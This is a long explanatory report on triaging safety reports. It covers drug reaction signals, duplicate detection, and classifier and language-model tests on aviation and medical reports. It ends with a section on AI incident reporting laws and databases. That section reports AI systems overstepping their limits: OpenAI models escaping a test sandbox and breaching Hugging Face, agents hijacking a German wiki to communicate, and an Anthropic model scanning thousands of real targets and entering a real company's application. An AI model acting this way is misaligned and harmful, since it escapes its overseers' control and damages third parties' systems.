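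The 26 are 43% of the 60 signals assessed, but two-thirds of the 39 that had an outcome by the end of the year. The final share for all 60 could be higher or lower than two-thirds, depending on the 21 unfinished cases.

### Why the stages do not form a funnel

The figures do not follow one group of reports from arrival to decision, so dividing 60 by 1.8 million does not show that one report in 30,000 leads to a signal. For example, a reaction may have its first two reports in 2022 and its third in November 2025. The agency may then review it in January 2026, and the committee may recommend a new warning in 2027. The reports, the review and the warning would count towards different years' figures.

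The stages also cover different material. About a third of the 1,201 potential signals did not come from screening the database, and the 27 signals from member states were not among the 1,201. Some of the 26 label changes arose from the member states' signals, so dividing 26 by the agency's 33 signals would not give the share of those 33 that led to a label change.

The committee received 33 signals for 1,201 detailed reviews, an approximate yield of 2.7%. This figure is provisional because 175 reviews remain open. That is about 36 reviews per signal, close to Uppsala's 32 first assessments per signal, though the two organisations define the steps differently.

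Good screening can still have a low yield. Many flagged pairs are real reactions that doctors already know about, which leaves nothing new to investigate. In the British data from the 1990s, 70% were of this kind. New harms are also rare among medicines that have been through trials and years of use, so even a good method will mostly raise false alarms. A stricter cut-off would raise the yield, but it would also miss more real harms.

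Detailed reviews fell 36%, from 1,888 in 2020 to 1,201 in 2025. Staff may have learned to discard false alarms sooner, or they may be missing more real risks. To find out which, the agency could take a random sample of the drug-reaction pairs it once set aside and count how many of the reactions have since been added to the product information.

A low yield is a better reason to stop screening when others already do the same work. From February 2018, the EU ran a pilot in which companies searched the EudraVigilance database for signals about their own products. By December 2025, companies had sent regulators 61 separate signal notifications. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one, which the committee evaluated in 2023. The EU has ended the pilot and dropped the duty to send such notifications. This will probably reduce protection very little, because the agency and national regulators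 screen the same database themselves.

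## Software that reads, groups and sorts report narratives

vigiRank gives a drug-reaction pair credit for having reports with narratives, but it ignores what the reporters wrote in them. To use the text itself, somebody has to read it, as NASA's analysts do with every report. Software can take over part of this work in four tasks.

| Task | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting duplicates | Two reports | A score for how likely they are to describe the same event | Merging two similar patients, or missing a pair with few details in common |
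| Assigning categories | One report and a fixed list of categories | One or more categories | Forcing an unfamiliar event into the nearest category |
| Discovering themes | Thousands of reports | Groups of similar reports, each with its most typical words | Grouping by vocabulary instead of by hazard |
| Ranking for human reading | A queue of reports | An order, or a flag on the urgent ones | Placing a grave but vaguely worded report near the bottom |

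### Two reports of one patient

The simplest way to find duplicates is to use a matching rule. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* treats two reports as duplicates if they agree on every compared field, or differ only by one missing item or a single character. A rule like this would miss two reports of the same case if the hospital coded a rash and the manufacturer coded dermatitis.

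The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's vigiMatch instead weighs the evidence for and against a match. It rewards each detail on which two reports agree and penalises each one on which they disagree. The size of the reward or penalty depends on how much more likely that result is if the reports describe the same case:

points = log2(probability if same case ÷ probability if unrelated)

The following numbers are invented, and assume that two reports of the same case nearly always name the same drug.

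| Comparison | Same case | Unrelated cases | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both name a drug found in 1 in 1,000 reports | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | +10.0 |
| Both name a drug found in 1 in 20 reports | 1 in 20 | 1 in 400 | +4.3 |
| The patients' sexes differ | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | −5.6 |
| One report omits the patient's age | – | – | 0 |

A shared rare drug is much stronger evidence that two reports are duplicates than a shared common one. A mismatch in the reaction subtracts fewer points than a mismatch in the drug, because people often code the same reaction differently. The software adds up the points and flags the pair if the total passes a threshold.

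The points are reliable only if the frequencies behind them fit the reports being compared. Suppose a drug appears in 1 in 10,000 reports worldwide, but in 1 in 10 reports from a country with a mass treatment campaign. Two reports from that country would earn 13.3 points for sharing the drug, when they should earn 3.3. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, found that the version of vigiMatch in routine use had this kind of problem. In one African country, removing the duplicates that vigiMatch suspected would have deleted 5,679 of 19,042 reports. A doctor checked 15 of the flagged pairs, and none was a real duplicate.

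Barrett and colleagues at the Uppsala centre built a new version that uses each country's own frequencies. It also extracts dates from the narratives and learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each kind of evidence. In the same African country, it would have removed 286 reports, and 6 of the 15 pairs the doctor checked were real duplicates.

| | Old version, drugs | New version, drugs | New version, vaccines |
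|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 41% | 54% | 92% |
| Recall, depending on the test set | 24–53% | 40–86% | 80–85% |

The doctor examined 100 flagged pairs for each column to measure precision. Her agreement with a second annotator was fairly good (kappa 0.67). With so few pairs, the gain in precision for drugs could be due to chance. The gain in recall is more convincing because it appeared in every set of confirmed drug duplicates, including sets from American, British, Dutch and Spanish organisations.

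At 54% precision, nearly half the flagged drug pairs are not duplicates, so merging them all automatically would remove real patients from the counts. The European Medicines Agency assessed 202,820 suspected pairs in 2025, or about 800 every working day. It produced 106,666 master reports that year, each combining the duplicates of one case. That was twice as many as in 2024, although it assessed slightly fewer pairs. The agency attributes the increase partly to a more precise weighting algorithm, but it had also produced 105,033 master reports in 2023, so 2024 may have been an unusual year.

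FDA staff have tried comparing whole narratives to find duplicate reports. According to Ma (2025), in *Natural Language Processing in FDA Post-Marketing Activities*, they used a language model to convert each narrative into numbers that represent its meaning, then measured how similar the numbers were. With a suitable threshold, the method caught 96% of duplicates and correctly rejected 96% of other pairs. However, a thousand reports form 499,500 pairs, and wrongly flagging 4% of them would produce about 20,000 false alarms. The method is therefore more useful for checking pairs that another method has already picked out. Ma suggests using it to support expert reviewers.

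### Assigning reports to known categories

A classifier learns from reports that experts have already labelled. New and Wallace (2025), in *Classifying Aviation Safety Reports*, used 425 reports from a university flight training programme. Experts labelled each report as involving pilot skill, airspace or mechanical problems, and the researchers trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, on between 20 and 60 examples of each category.

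They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. With 60 examples per category, the classifier consistently scored above 0.90. It did worse when the researchers added "distractors", similar-looking reports that belonged to none of the three categories. Most reports in a real queue would be distractors.

Sixty examples take up little of experts' time. But the three categories are easy to tell apart, and the researchers excluded narratives of fewer than 25 words, which the classifier handled less reliably, so someone would still have to read those.

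Human factors, such as fatigue or poor communication, are harder to label. In *Project AVIAN-S*, Hinson, Bynum and colleagues trained a model on more than 50,000 rows of manually classified aviation safety data to find these factors. They intended it for large collections, such as NASA's public database, that researchers otherwise read and label themselves.

### Finding themes without a list

Topic modelling does not need reports that people have already labelled. The software finds words that tend to occur together and groups reports that share them. It describes each group by its most typical words, and an analyst decides whether those words point to a hazard.

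Paradis, Kazman and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Emerging Safety Threats Through Topic Modeling*, tested whether topic modeling would reveal Covid-19 as a new theme in NASA's aviation reports from 2020 without anyone telling the software to look for it. They linked similar topics over time into timelines. Covid-19 did emerge, and the typical words made the theme obvious. NASA's analysts had separately identified 1,213 reports related to Covid-19, and the relevant timelines contained more than 70% of them.

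An analyst following only those timelines would have missed up to about 360 reports. The 70% also measures only recall, so the timelines may have included many unrelated reports. Covid-19 was probably an easy test, because it brought new words into aviation reports and the researchers already knew that it mattered. The danger near Reagan National would have been harder to find, because pilots had been writing about helicopters, runways and traffic there for decades.

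The same researchers acknowledged that a topic is useful only if analysts can understand it. They found earlier methods of testing this poorly defined, so they designed a way to test it with users in *A Survey Protocol to Assess Meaningfulness and Usefulness of Automated Topic Finding*.

### Fifty urgent reports in ten thousand

Ranking software can save the most reading, but its mistakes are the hardest to notice. Suppose 10,000 reports arrive, 50 of them urgent, and a classifier flags 90% of the urgent reports and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

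| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 498 | 543 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,452 | 9,457 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Because non-urgent reports outnumber urgent ones by 199 to 1, only 8% of the flagged reports are urgent, even though the classifier is right about 95% of all reports. Flagging still reduces the reading, because staff have to read about 12 flagged reports to find an urgent one, compared with 200 if they read at random.

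*Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* describes a similar result from a study in which software searched cancer patients' records for harm from their treatment. The software found about 95% of the cases and correctly rejected about 94% of the rest, but only about 15% of its flags were correct. The review concludes that such output is better used as a cue for a human reader than as a final label.

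The five missed reports are a more difficult problem. Suppose staff check the classifier by reading 500 randomly chosen unflagged reports. On average they will find

500 × 5 ÷ 9,457 ≈ 0.26

of a missed report, and there is about a 76% chance that they will find none. A clean audit would therefore prove little. Even if the classifier had missed 25 of the 50 urgent reports, the audit would still come out clean about a quarter of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, staff would have to read about 4,260 unflagged reports, which would defeat the purpose of the classifier.

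Other checks take less work. Staff could pool the results of monthly audits, which should turn up about three missed reports in a year if every month is like this one. They could also read more of the reports that scored just below the cut-off, though this would not reveal urgent reports with very low scores. Or they could add old reports known to be urgent to the queue. If the classifier flags 90 out of 100, its recall for reports of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. This check gives the most information for the effort, but it covers only kinds of danger that somebody has already recognised.

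### Large language models on aviation and drug reports

Large language models need few or no labelled examples, because a user can describe the task in words. Most published tests are small. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so scores would probably be higher now.

*Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to identify the human factors behind aviation accidents. It used the same standard classification of human error that the air traffic specialists in the earlier trial had applied inconsistently. The model gave the complete set of correct labels 18% of the time, up from 4% before training, and was at least partly right 88% of the time. It did better on key measures than two larger general-purpose models. An 18% exact match rate is too low for automatic labelling, but no model can match the labels perfectly if trained people often disagree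 about them.

*Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could judge how likely a drug was to have caused a reaction. The study used 55 cases from the FDA's database, involving 337 judgements about individual drugs. Three experts judged each drug independently, with agreement measured at a kappa of 0.762, and their majority view became the reference standard.

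The four models, from OpenAI and Google, agreed with the experts on 58% to 80% of the judgements, depending on the model and the instructions. Kappa ranged from 0.37 to 0.64. The lowest accuracy was below the 61% that a program would have scored by always answering "unlikely". One of the best combinations of model and instructions did well on every common category except one.

| Experts' verdict | Judgements | Model's F1 score |
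|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5 | 0.79 |
| Probable | 87 | 0.79 |
| Possible | 39 | 0.29 |
| Unlikely | 205 | 0.90 |

Triage most needs help with the "possible" cases, because the clear cases at either end are easier for everyone. The model gave nearly the same answers in five repeated runs, so taking the most common answer would not have corrected most of its errors.

In *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models the easier task of naming the drug most likely to be responsible. They used 50 FDA reports, of which 45 had enough information, and three experts again set the standard. The models named a drug that the experts considered a main suspect in 87% to 92% of cases. Four pharmacy students averaged 87%, and the main suspect listed in the original report matched the experts' view in 78%. The experts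 accepted more than one drug in 28 of the 45 cases, which made a correct answer easier. The people who filed the reports may also have known things about the patient that did not fit into the database fields.

The two studies come from overlapping teams and probably share the same 50 reports, so they are not independent confirmation of each other. They also used unusually good reports. Jung and colleagues required each report to list several drugs and give exact dates for the drugs and the reaction. Only 5,346 reports from 2024 qualified, fewer than 4 in every 1,000. In both studies, the researchers gave the models tidy summaries of coded fields instead of narratives, and Ha and colleagues say tests on raw narratives are still needed.

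### Large language models on patient safety reports

Medical records and complaints are a better test of how well models handle ordinary prose. The oncology pharmacy review describes a study in which GPT models identified harm from cancer treatment in clinical notes at two American centres, with F1 scores of only 0.56 to 0.59. But the time saved may justify some errors. In another study, a language model cut the time needed to review about 9,000 patients' records from nine weeks to ten minutes.

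*Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models* tested three models on complaints about general practice. The models matched the reference classification of a complaint's broad subject 78% to 81% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.62. For harm to the patient, the two best models matched it 74% and 75% of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.16 to 0.18. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement, presumably because most complaints had the same level of harm. All three models also did poorly at grading severity. The models could probably send a complaint to the right department, but they should not decide which complaint is most urgent.

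Tests on hospital incident reports are even smaller. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026) asked four models to find the root causes of 19 radiation treatment incidents, and assessed the answers partly by expert judgement. The incident reports were public, so the models may have seen some of them, or discussions of them, during training. A hospital could better judge how a model would handle its own reports by testing it on unpublished ones.

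### Tools that regulators use

Regulators' software is more modest than these experiments. The Uppsala centre has used vigiMatch since 2014, but stopped applying the older version to vaccine reports because it produced too many false alarms. The European agency has introduced an algorithm that finds reports about pregnancy. The agency's 2025 projects on automatic literature review and case assessment were still pilots.

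The FDA's main tool for reviewers is the Information Visualization Platform, or InfoViP. It extracts details from narratives, combines them with the coded fields, and classifies reports by the quality of their information, according to HHS's *Information Visualization Platform (InfoViP) to Support Analysis of adverse event reports*. This helps reviewers decide which reports to examine first, though a well-documented report may not be urgent. An FDA official quoted in Eglovitch's *Official* (2024) said the agency launched InfoViP in 2022. HHS's 2024 inventory of AI projects still listed it as under acquisition or development, so its use may have been limited.

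The agency also has an algorithm that uses both narratives and coded fields to find duplicate reports in its drug database. The HHS inventory entry, *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*, lists its stage as "Implementation and Assessment" and gives no implementation date. Elsa, the FDA's general language model for staff, can summarise adverse events. The FDA says its new AEMS database includes AI tools for digitising reports and removing personal information.

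Some of the most useful software is simple. Ma describes a program that searched each narrative for the first number followed by "years" or "years old". It filled in the patient's age on about a million reports from 2002 to 2018, and cut the share with no age from 37% to 27%. For children under six, it more than doubled the number of reports with a known age. It can make mistakes, for example if a report about a baby begins with the mother's age, but a reviewer can easily see why.

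FDA officials quoted in Citeline's *AI and Adverse Events* said that judging whether a drug caused a reaction still requires human expertise. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* explains that, under the agency's draft guidance of January 2025, the evidence a model needs depends on how people will use it and what would happen if it were wrong. This is a sensible approach, and it means that software that excludes reports from human review needs much stronger evidence than software that fills in a missing age.

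### Hazards the software has not met

A classifier can choose only among the categories it has learned. New and Wallace acknowledge that their method cannot identify previously unknown threats. Many classifiers pick the category with the highest score, even if every score is low. If the training data included no drones, a classifier might file the first drone sightings under birds, where analysts would have little reason to look for them.

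One safeguard against missing new hazards is to let the software leave a report unclassified when no category fits well, and have a person read it. Analysts can also run a topic model on the unclassified reports to see whether they have something in common. Neither method helps if the software assigns a report of a new hazard to an existing category with high confidence, so someone still has to read a random sample of reports from every category.

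Language models can also invent details. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024) describes a check on a model that translated drug safety reports. If the translation contained a drug name missing from the original, the software flagged it and could send the case to a human reviewer. In a test on 20 cases, it caught every invented drug name. The check worked less well for reactions. It found many mismatches even in the human reference translations, probably because people describe reactions in ordinary words that have several valid translations.

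### Reviewers who trust the score, or stop trusting it

Having a person check the output is the most common safeguard, but it depends on the person paying attention. In the worked example, 11 of every 12 flagged reports are false alarms, and a reviewer who has dismissed 30 in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly. Barrett and colleagues provide some evidence that this happens, describing an earlier evaluation in which assessors at national authorities had wrongly rejected real duplicates because false alarms had overwhelmed them.

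Reviewers can also rely on a score too much. Agreement between the British regulator's scoring system and its expert meeting rose sharply once people at the meeting could see the score before deciding. A good precaution is to hide the score for a random share of reports until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. This would show how often reviewers' independent judgements differ from the software's scores, and it would add almost no work because staff have to read those reports anyway.

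### Confidentiality and changes in reporting style

Safety narratives often contain enough detail to identify a patient or a pilot, so organisations may not want to send them to an outside company's model. New and Wallace ran their classifier on a high-end gaming laptop, and an airline could do the same to keep its reports on its own network.

Removing personal details protects people, but it makes duplicate reports harder to find. vigiMatch used to compare patients' initials, which are no longer available in the WHO's database. Some pairs that national authorities had confirmed as duplicates contain too little information in the WHO's version for even a human expert to recognise them. The European agency published new guidance in 2025 on which personal data to mask in reports, after an audit by the EU's data protection supervisor. It is probably best for the organisation that first receives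 a report to look for duplicates before removing the details. A unique case number would also help if everyone who forwarded the report kept it unchanged, as *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* recommends.

Software can also become less accurate without anyone changing it, because the reports change. New and Wallace gave their classifier a dictionary of 87 abbreviations and other terms, including some for local airports, which another flight school would have to rewrite. Barrett and colleagues warn that their training examples may stop representing the duplicates in the database. If reporters start using language models to write their narratives, unrelated reports may become more similar in wording, and a threshold based on similar wording would then produce more false alarms. Organisations should therefore regularly have experts label new reports and repeat the original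 tests on them, separately for each country or type of reporter. An overall average could have hidden the fact that the old vigiMatch would have deleted 30% of the reports from one African country.

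## Where reports about general-purpose AI go and what they contain

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of the models escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* says the models had found a vulnerability in a proxy for a software package registry.

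A suspected drug reaction in the EU ends up in the EudraVigilance database whether a doctor, a patient or a company reports it. Reports about general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many different tasks, have no common destination. An event like the Hugging Face breach can lead to a confidential report to a regulator, a researcher's description of the flaw and dozens of news stories, with no case number to connect them.

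| Channel | Who receives the report | What triggers it | Who has to look into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The European Commission's AI Office | A serious incident involving one of the most advanced models | The developer, if it has signed the EU's code of practice |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | The office, which must review developers' reports |
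| User complaints | The company | Anything a user objects to | Usually nobody outside the company |
| Researchers' flaw reports | Usually the developer | A weakness, whether or not it has caused harm | Nobody, unless the developer has promised to |
| Public databases | Editors or software | Mostly news coverage | Nobody |

### Deadlines in the European Union

Under Article 55 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a company whose general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The reporting duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce it only on 2 August 2026, including through fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

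The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (also on artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". The code is voluntary, but most of the relevant providers have signed it, and the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance.

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
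| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. Companies have twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, perhaps because an attack may still be spreading. The deadlines therefore don't rank incidents by severity. They also bind only the companies, so the AI Office can read the reports in any order.

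The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The root cause analysis can come later. Companies must send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They may also add similar incidents to the report on the first one, so the number of filings may understate the number of events, as with the FDA's summary reports on devices.

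The code does not require companies to report a near miss on its own. They include near misses only when these form a pattern that is probably connected to a serious incident. If aviation had used this rule in 1974, the airline whose crew narrowly missed the mountain near Dulles would not have had to report the event.

A separate duty, in Article 73, will require providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in the administration of justice, to report serious incidents to national authorities. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that an amending regulation postponed the rules for these systems. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The bank still lists the Commission's guidance on Article 73 as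 a draft.

### What happens to a European report

Companies that have signed the code must investigate the causes of their own serious incidents. The AI Office can demand information or access to a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the office "may" use these powers if technical discussions with the company are not enough. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, a specialist at the campaign group SaferAI says only about 35 people at the office work on enforcement. She wants them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That is a sensible way to allocate staff, but it ranks companies rather than reports. The office does not appear to have published a procedure for ranking reports or a count of those it has received.

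At least one report is public knowledge. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message each other. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had reported this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The incident happened in the spring, but the spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was late. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency publishes the share of drug reaction reports that arrive on time.

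### California, New York and the question of what counts

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Under the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, developers have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

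- access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or their alteration or theft, without permission, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

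Nobody is known to have been injured in the Hugging Face breach, so only the last category could plausibly apply. Whether it does depends on whether escaping from a sandbox counts as deception, and on whether a test of hacking skills is "designed" to provoke an escape. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, concludes that California's law did not cover the breach. The Institute for Law & AI considers the answer "far from clear" under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. In practice, the developer's lawyers make the first triage decision, before any official hears of the event.

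California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. The law does not specify which it should read first. The office's first annual summary, with anonymised totals, is due from January 2027, so there are no official state counts yet.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the version agreed when the governor signed it in December 2025, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred. A company that has to report the same incident in both states will therefore have to meet the shorter deadline.

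California may also expand its incident reporting requirements. In September 2026 its governor ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on expanded incident reporting, among other things, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps on 18 November, but recommendations do not change the reporting duty until they become law.

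### Complaints and flaws

Most people who get a dangerous answer from a chatbot can only complain to the company that runs it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that China has required companies since 2023 to provide a channel for such complaints. The EU's code asks companies to tell users and business customers how to report serious incidents. Neither measure lets outsiders see the complaints or how the company sorts them.

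The AI Office also opened its own channels in August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists one for complaints, one for whistleblowers and one for businesses that build on someone else's model, all for suspected violations of the Act. A user harmed by a chatbot would have to allege that a company broke the law, which patients don't have to do when they report a side effect such as a rash.

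Researchers often find a flaw, such as a phrasing that makes a model ignore its safety rules, before it has hurt anyone. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* argues that every stage of reporting such flaws is broken, from finding the right recipient to giving them the information they need. Its team has built a demonstration of FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system. A shared form would help reviewers triage reports by making them easier to compare, but it would not oblige companies to fix the flaws.

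Developers also brief each other and governments informally about new risks. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes these voluntary exchanges from incident reporting, which it defines as formal notification. Informal briefings may be faster and more candid, but outsiders cannot count them or check what happened next.

### Three databases built on news

Because the official reports are confidential, most public figures on AI incidents come from databases that rely heavily on news.

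| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public submissions, which editors filter | Software that searches the web for news | The AI Incident Database |
| Unit | An incident, with related reports grouped under it | A news event | The same incidents |
| Severity | Classifications from outside groups | Incident or hazard, with the type of harm | A rating for each of ten types of harm |
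| Duplicates | Grouped under one number | Sometimes separate entries | Same grouping as the database |

The AI Incident Database had numbered more than 1,600 incidents by July 2026. Its *AI agent system developers* page shows 12 reports under the Hugging Face breach and 16 under another case. In that case, an Anthropic research model looking for a fictional target reportedly scanned about 9,000 real ones and got into a real company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

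The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has at least three entries on the Hugging Face breach. The first, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dates from 21 July and classifies the breach as disruption of critical infrastructure. A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) classifies it as a cybersecurity breach, adds four more platforms and identifies the AI system as ChatGPT. In August, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combines the breach with incidents involving Meta and Anthropic, and classifies them together as harm to property and "the AI ecosystem".

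The monitor has split one breach across several entries and merged several companies' incidents into one. Software wrote the summaries, and the changing categories show why someone should check them. Under the EU's code, classifying an incident as a "cybersecurity breach" rather than "infrastructure" could extend the reporting deadline from two days to five.

The monitor also has an entry for a reorganisation, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), which is not an incident in the ordinary sense. A hazard monitor has good reason to record such a change because it may well make accidents more likely, but counting every entry as an accident would give the wrong total.

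### Language models against two human coders

The MIT tracker uses a language model to classify each incident. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test of whether models could do this as consistently as people. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final answer for each. The tracker's developers compared eight models' classifications with these answers.

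The two people agreed only modestly on severity, with a weighted kappa of 0.31. In this measure, a disagreement of two grades counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. They agreed more when assigning incidents to the AI Act's risk levels, with a kappa of 0.56.

Several models matched or beat the human figure for severity, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels. The researchers then used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to analyse the mistakes and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human figures on every classification. It also gave the same answer in repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

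These results are less impressive than they sound because the test used only ten incidents. For some classifications, a single changed answer moved the score by ten percentage points. The researchers also used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions and to run the final test, so the gain may not carry over to new incidents. They plan to keep a separate set for later checks.

The third problem is that the researchers compared the models with the final answers two people had reached after discussion, but compared each person only with the other. Discussion removes some individual mistakes, so a model exactly as good as one reviewer would probably agree with the final answers more often than the reviewers agreed with each other, and could therefore appear better than them. A fairer test would have a third person classify the incidents and compare their answers with the same final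 answers.

Newer models would probably score higher, but they would still need a better standard to be scored against. The kappa between human raters was only 0.31, which suggests that the severity scale or the news reports leave too much to interpretation. It is reasonable to use the tracker to find similar incidents, but too early to use its severity ratings to decide which incidents to investigate.

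### Why news counts are not incident rates

The AI Incident Database lists the Hugging Face breach as one incident with 12 reports, while the OECD monitor counts it at least three times. Better matching of duplicates could fix this inconsistency, but the total would still not be a rate.

As with drugs and devices, the count also depends on usage and publicity. If the use of AI agents grew by half in a year and journalists became twice as likely to cover their failures, the count would triple (1.5 × 2 = 3) even if the agents were no more dangerous per task. The count could also fall while the problem grew, because the first AI agent to break into a real company gets news coverage but the fiftieth may not.

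Some kinds of harm are also more likely to make the news than others. A company being hacked is newsworthy, but a chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly wrong advice about their medicines may never be reported, because each conversation is private and many users will not know that the advice was wrong. Journalists also often learn about a failure inside a company only if the company discloses it.

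This matters because people already use the counts to describe trends. According to MIT, the *World Disasters Report* and *Time* magazine have both used the tracker's results. The databases are good for finding examples and for showing that a type of failure has happened at least once. Measuring how often it happens requires usage figures, which the companies have, and a consistent way of looking for failures among those uses.

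### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven design choices. The last column lists the consequences that experience in aviation and medicine suggests.

| Choice | Options | Consequence for triage |
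|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning favours new hazards, accountability favours harm and broken rules |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, companies, employees, governments and others | More senders mean more duplicates but fuller accounts |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Each needs different experts |
| How far the risk developed | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | Accepting earlier stages brings in many more reports |
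| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | A legal duty needs a threshold that people can apply |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Nobody can question an anonymous reporter later |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Priority depends on what the recipient can do |

They found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the possibility of a fine discourages people from reporting their own mistakes. They suggest a separate system for each. The AI Office has one channel for developers' incident reports and can also fine the companies that send them, so those companies may write carefully worded legal documents instead of the candid reports it needs. That is a reason to add a confidential channel, but not to drop the legal duty to report, because companies could keep quiet about their worst incidents if all reporting were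 voluntary.

Eight of the nine industries have systems other than independent databases. The databases for AI lack support from companies and governments, and often contain too little detail to learn from. Most of the main contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. By contrast, the American directory of dam incidents draws on federal programmes, engineers and professional organisations, which have information about dams that would not be available to a newspaper.

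Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. One study they cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that others had already sent. Staff who sort AI reports should therefore merge duplicates and keep the information each one adds. In an incident with an AI agent, the developer may have the model's logs, the business using the agent may know its permissions, and only the victim may know what it damaged.

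### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026, companies proposed a learning system of this kind for security incidents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), written by contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat, Hugging Face and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance. It presents NASA's reporting system as an example of how an industry can learn from confidential reports.

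Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a draft under which members would report any case in which an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission. They would also report certain near misses. The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that believing an environment was simulated does not excuse a failure to report. It would therefore cover the incident in which the Anthropic model mistook a real company for its fictional target.

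The draft sets four steps with deadlines:

- Members notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive gives a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.
- They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate.
- They report on the remedy within 90 days.

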